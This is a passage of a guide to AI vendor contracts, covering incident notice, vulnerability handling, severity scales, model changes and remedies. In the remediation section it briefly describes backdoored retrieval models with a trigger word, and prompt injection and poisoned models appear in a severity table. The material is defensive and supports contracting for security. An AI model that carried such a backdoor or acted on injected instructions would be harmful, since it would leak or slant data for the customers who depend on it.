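In *FLARE-AI*, a survey of how outsiders report AI flaws, AI developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) that they need the model, version, access channel and location to fix a flaw, because one model reaches people through many products. Customers need the same facts from the developer, which supports asking for model details and regions in the contract.

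A provider is most likely to resist supplying the list of affected requests, because it must record which files it used to answer each request. These records need not include the prompts. At an assumed 500 bytes per request, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would write 5 GB a day, or 450 GB over 90 days, which is a small amount of storage for such a business. A provider may also refuse to describe the attack method before it has fixed the vulnerability. That is reasonable, and the table doesn't require earlier disclosure.

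The provider's duty to report incidents should continue after the contract ends. A company that changes provider in March may still be relying on answers from February when the old provider discovers in June that someone had altered the model.

### Suppliers, police requests and blame

Notice deadlines add up along a chain of companies. The total delay is shorter if each company has 12 hours to report a problem it discovers but only four to forward a notice it receives, since forwarding needs no investigation. A laboratory's notice would then reach the end customer within 20 hours of discovery, even if a cloud host and an integrator each used its full four hours. Confidentiality terms will block forwarding unless every contract in the chain permits it.

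Torkin Manes advises customers to require vendors to bind their suppliers to all AI-related duties, and National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) says the vendor should be responsible for those suppliers' actions and omissions. This is fair where the vendor has a contract with the suppliers, since it chose them. But Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that contractors may have no direct contract with some of the AI companies they would be responsible for. For an open-weight model, the integrator can promise only to check the publisher's signatures and announcements and to pass on anything relevant within four hours.

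A large customer can avoid the problem by buying the AI service itself and authorising the integrator to work on it. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) says this structure appeals to many companies, largely because of internal privacy and security requirements. The customer also receives the model company's notices directly.

Police sometimes ask a breached company to delay telling customers while they trace the intruder. The contract should permit that delay but limit it, so that the provider can't use it as an excuse for withholding notice. US health-privacy rules offer a usable pattern: a written request from the authorities sets the length of the delay, and an oral request allows at most 30 days. The provider should withhold only what the authorities name, and should still tell customers to switch to another model version if it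 can do so without giving the reason.

Provider lawyers worry that a customer will use an early notice as an admission of fault in court, and they may delay the notice to edit it. A sentence stating that a notice is not an admission of fault removes most of that worry with little disadvantage to the customer. It should cover only the act of giving notice, so that the customer can still rely on the facts, such as the dates on which an altered model was running.

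### Flaws that nobody has exploited yet

A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident. The contract needs a separate procedure for vulnerabilities, because notifying customers of every one within 12 hours would overwhelm them with messages and give attackers a list of unfixed weaknesses.

The procedure starts with a way to report vulnerabilities. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires AI developers and operators to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. In practice, reporting channels are hard to use. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous. One system had 53 fields and another had seven. Many AI researchers did not know these channels existed. The team built a free form that requires six answers and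 can send one machine-readable report to several organisations, but has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

In the contract, a provider can name a reporting channel and commit to replying within two working days and not suing people who report in good faith. Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, looked for elements including safe harbour, service commitments, scope and disclosure rules in AI vendors' policies. Providers worried about receiving too many weak reports can reject any that don't state the model, version and access channel.

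Fix times normally depend on severity, and published severity scales for AI disagree badly about tampering:

| Scale | Highest rating | Poisoned or altered models | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Prompt injection that leaks another user's data or acts for them with no click; theft of confidential weights | Neither of its two security categories covers altering a model | In or out of scope, with no severity rating |
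| Red Hat | Easily exploited flaws that expose or change other users' data without any action by a user | Poisoning through adversarial fine-tuning is "Low", the bottom level | Not a vulnerability |
| Bugcrowd's *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* | P1 | Poisoning of training data is P1 | |

A contract that adopted "the provider's severity ratings" could therefore put a poisoned model at the top or bottom of the queue. Neither the Microsoft nor the Red Hat scale sets a date for a fix. In *Beyond CVSS*, Intigriti, which runs bug-reporting programmes commercially, argues that CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, still suits many AI security findings, but that harmful or misleading answers need a scale based on the customer's own worst outcomes. The point is sound, because the severity of a poisoned model depends on what the customer uses it for,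 which the provider may not know.

The type of flaw matters as much as its severity. If loader code runs untrusted code, a programmer can correct a few lines and release an update, but a flaw in a model's behaviour has no such lines to correct. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026) identifies 31 classes of AI vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws because they arise from the training data and the way models learn.

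The provider can filter requests, roll back to an earlier model or retrain. Each can fail, as the backdoored retrievers that Xu and colleagues built show:

- **Filtering.** A filter that blocked the trigger word "author" would also have refused every ordinary question that contained it.
- **Rollback.** This works only if the earlier version lacks the flaw. With an embedding model, the customer may also have to re-embed its documents.
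- **Retraining.** Further training on clean data left most of the damage in place.

No provider can honestly promise a date by which retraining will have worked, but it can promise to contain the flaw and produce a plan. These figures are starting points for negotiation:

| Severity, judged by the effect on the customer | Flaw in code | Flaw in the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: an attacker can read the customer's data, act in its name or alter the model, with no action by a user | Contain in 24 hours, fix in 7 days | Contain in 24 hours, dated plan in 7 days |
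| Important: the same, but only if a user does something | Fix in 30 days | Contain in 7 days, dated plan in 30 days |
| Moderate: lesser harm, such as a slower service | Fix in 90 days | Address in the next version |

Hugging Face took 43 days to release its corrected Diffusers library after Zafran's first report. Those flaws needed a user to load a malicious repository, so they would count as "important", and the fix would have missed the 30-day deadline by 13 days. Hugging Face offers the library for free and had no deadline to meet, but the case suggests that 30 days is demanding but not unreasonable. Some evidence suggests that AI flaws take longer to fix than others. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) reports that organisations had fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws that the testing company Cobalt found in language-model applications,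 the lowest rate for any kind of application it tests. Cobalt sells such tests, and its figures may not reflect how the large model companies perform.

Providers should publish advisories in a form that software can read, because a company that uses many models cannot monitor a separate blog for each one. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is an existing format for this. A related format, VEX, lets a supplier state that a product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. If the advisory gives the digests of affected models, the customer's software can compare them with its inventory within minutes. A hosted model has no public digest, so the advisory has to identify it by name, version and dates.

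### Signed releases, model changes and audits

A provider can give notice of a model change only if it detects the change, so the contract should require the provider to check the digests of the model's files every time it loads them and to record the result. This is not an unusual demand, because ETSI already requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others. It also says developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works.

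The contract should require the provider to sign every release of a model the customer downloads, and it should name the signer so that the customer doesn't have to rely on the download page for that identity. It should also require the provider to supply a provenance attestation and a bill of materials on request. If the provider refuses to list its training data, a summary signed by an outside auditor is a fair substitute.

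Torkin Manes recommends that the vendor give 60 days' written notice before replacing or materially changing a model, and get the customer's consent to any substitution. The notice is reasonable, but requiring consent is unrealistic when thousands of customers share one copy of the model, since any of them could block an improvement for the rest. A right to leave with a refund protects the customer nearly as well. Torkin Manes also suggests that the vendor first have 30 days to offer an equivalent model at no extra cost, and that it provide 90 days of help with the move if the customer still leaves.

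The customer then needs time to test the successor. Following GSA's clause, 30 days of access to both models is a sensible minimum for a major version. Zava advises buyers to ask when that period starts and which address they can call while the old model is still running. The period should start when the customer can use the successor, because a notice alone gives the customer nothing to test. ETSI recommends preview access and versioned interfaces, which let customers choose a version by name. For embedding models, the contract should forbid the provider from returning an incompatible model's vectors under the old model's name.

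The contract should let the provider change the model immediately to stop an attack, without waiting 60 days, as long as it gives notice within 24 hours and describes the expected effect on the model's answers.

Audit rights are the term suppliers most predictably cut back. *Cybersecurity Contracts* lists redlines such as limiting the audit to documents, restricting access and charging for longer visits. A provider with thousands of customers cannot let each one inspect its servers, and an inspection could expose other customers' data. A workable compromise is an annual independent audit report, plus the customer's right to send an auditor to examine the relevant records after a reportable incident.

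### Remedies

Uptime credits don't cover an altered model, because it still answers every request. Credits can also leave the customer worse off, because providers' standard forms almost always make them the only remedy for a service-level failure, according to National Law Review's *Cloud Service Outages*. The customer should delete that wording, or at least ensure that an altered or substituted model does not count as a service-level failure.

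Suppose the engineering firm that got three days of slanted advice on pumps pays $20,000 a month. A refund for those days would be $2,000, but reviewing 600 answers at 15 minutes each, with staff costing $100 an hour, would cost $15,000. Few standard terms would cover that. LexBlog notes that the customer's own costs, such as forensic work, repairs and lost business, often fall outside indemnities, which usually cover third-party claims. The contract should explicitly cover the costs of reviewing affected answers, re-embedding documents, investigating the incident and notifying others.

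A provider's best objection is that it has many customers. If 5,000 firms each claimed $15,000, one edited template would cost it $75 million, so it will insist on a cap. National Law Review describes a compromise called a "supercap", which multiplies the general cap for certain kinds of harm. If the general cap is a year's fees, or $240,000 here, a supercap of three times that would be $720,000.

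The contract could also use the supercap to encourage prompt notice. The general cap would apply if the provider meets the 12-hour deadline, and the supercap would apply if it gives notice late without a police request. This gives the provider a financial reason to give notice promptly, which a flat cap does not. The customer should also be able to end the contract and receive a refund of unused fees after a late notice or a second incident within a year.

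### Two model clauses

The first clause covers incidents and the second covers changes. A lawyer would need to adapt both to the governing law and to the rest of the contract.

> **Incident notice.** "Model" includes the weights, tokenizer, templates, adapters, precision and added instructions. A Reportable Incident is unauthorised access to Customer Data; unauthorised alteration of the Model or of the systems that serve it; theft or misuse of a key that signs the Model; serving a Model other than the agreed one, if this is deliberate or affects more than 1% of requests in any hour; exploitation of a flaw in the Service; or any such event at a supplier that may affect the Customer. The Provider will notify the Customer's security contact by email and telephone within 12 hours after its staff have reasonable grounds to believe that a Reportable Incident has happened, or within 4 hours after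 receiving a supplier's notice of one. The notice will identify the Model, dates and regions as far as known. The Provider will send digests, affected requests, known effects and a list of preserved logs within a further 48 hours, and a final report within 21 days of the first notice. The Provider may delay only what a law-enforcement authority asks it in writing to withhold, and only for the period requested. Notice is not an admission of fault. This clause survives termination.

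> **Model changes.** The Provider will give 60 days' notice before it replaces, retires or materially changes the Model. For at least 30 of those days, the Customer will have working access to both the old and the new Model. The Provider may change the Model sooner to stop an attack, and will then explain the change within 24 hours. The Provider will not return embeddings from an incompatible Model under an existing name. Within 60 days after any material change, the Customer may end this agreement and receive a refund of unused prepaid fees.

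### A shorter version for a buyer with no bargaining power

A small company that buys access with a credit card cannot negotiate any of this. A company with a sales contact may get a little. Slides from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery (2022) advise customers who face a take-it-or-leave-it supplier to find the one or two most important things and work them into whatever document is negotiable, which is often the order form. For model integrity, those are the dates of an incident and a way out:

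> The Provider will notify the Customer within 72 hours after discovering that someone altered the Model or that the Service ran a different model. The notice will identify the Model and the dates. The Customer may then end this agreement and receive a refund of unused prepaid fees.

A 72-hour notice period is too long for a customer that must itself report incidents within 24 hours, but many providers already work to a 72-hour deadline under the GDPR, so they have less reason to refuse it. The dates of the incident are more useful to the customer than fast notice, because they let it limit its review to the affected period.

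A buyer that gets none of these terms can still reduce its dependence on the provider. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, urges companies to have a plan B before a tool becomes too embedded in the business. In practice, that means choosing a dated model version where the provider offers one, logging the model name and time of each request, and running a fixed set of test questions daily. The company should also keep its original documents and try a second provider's model on its own test questions while the first still works.
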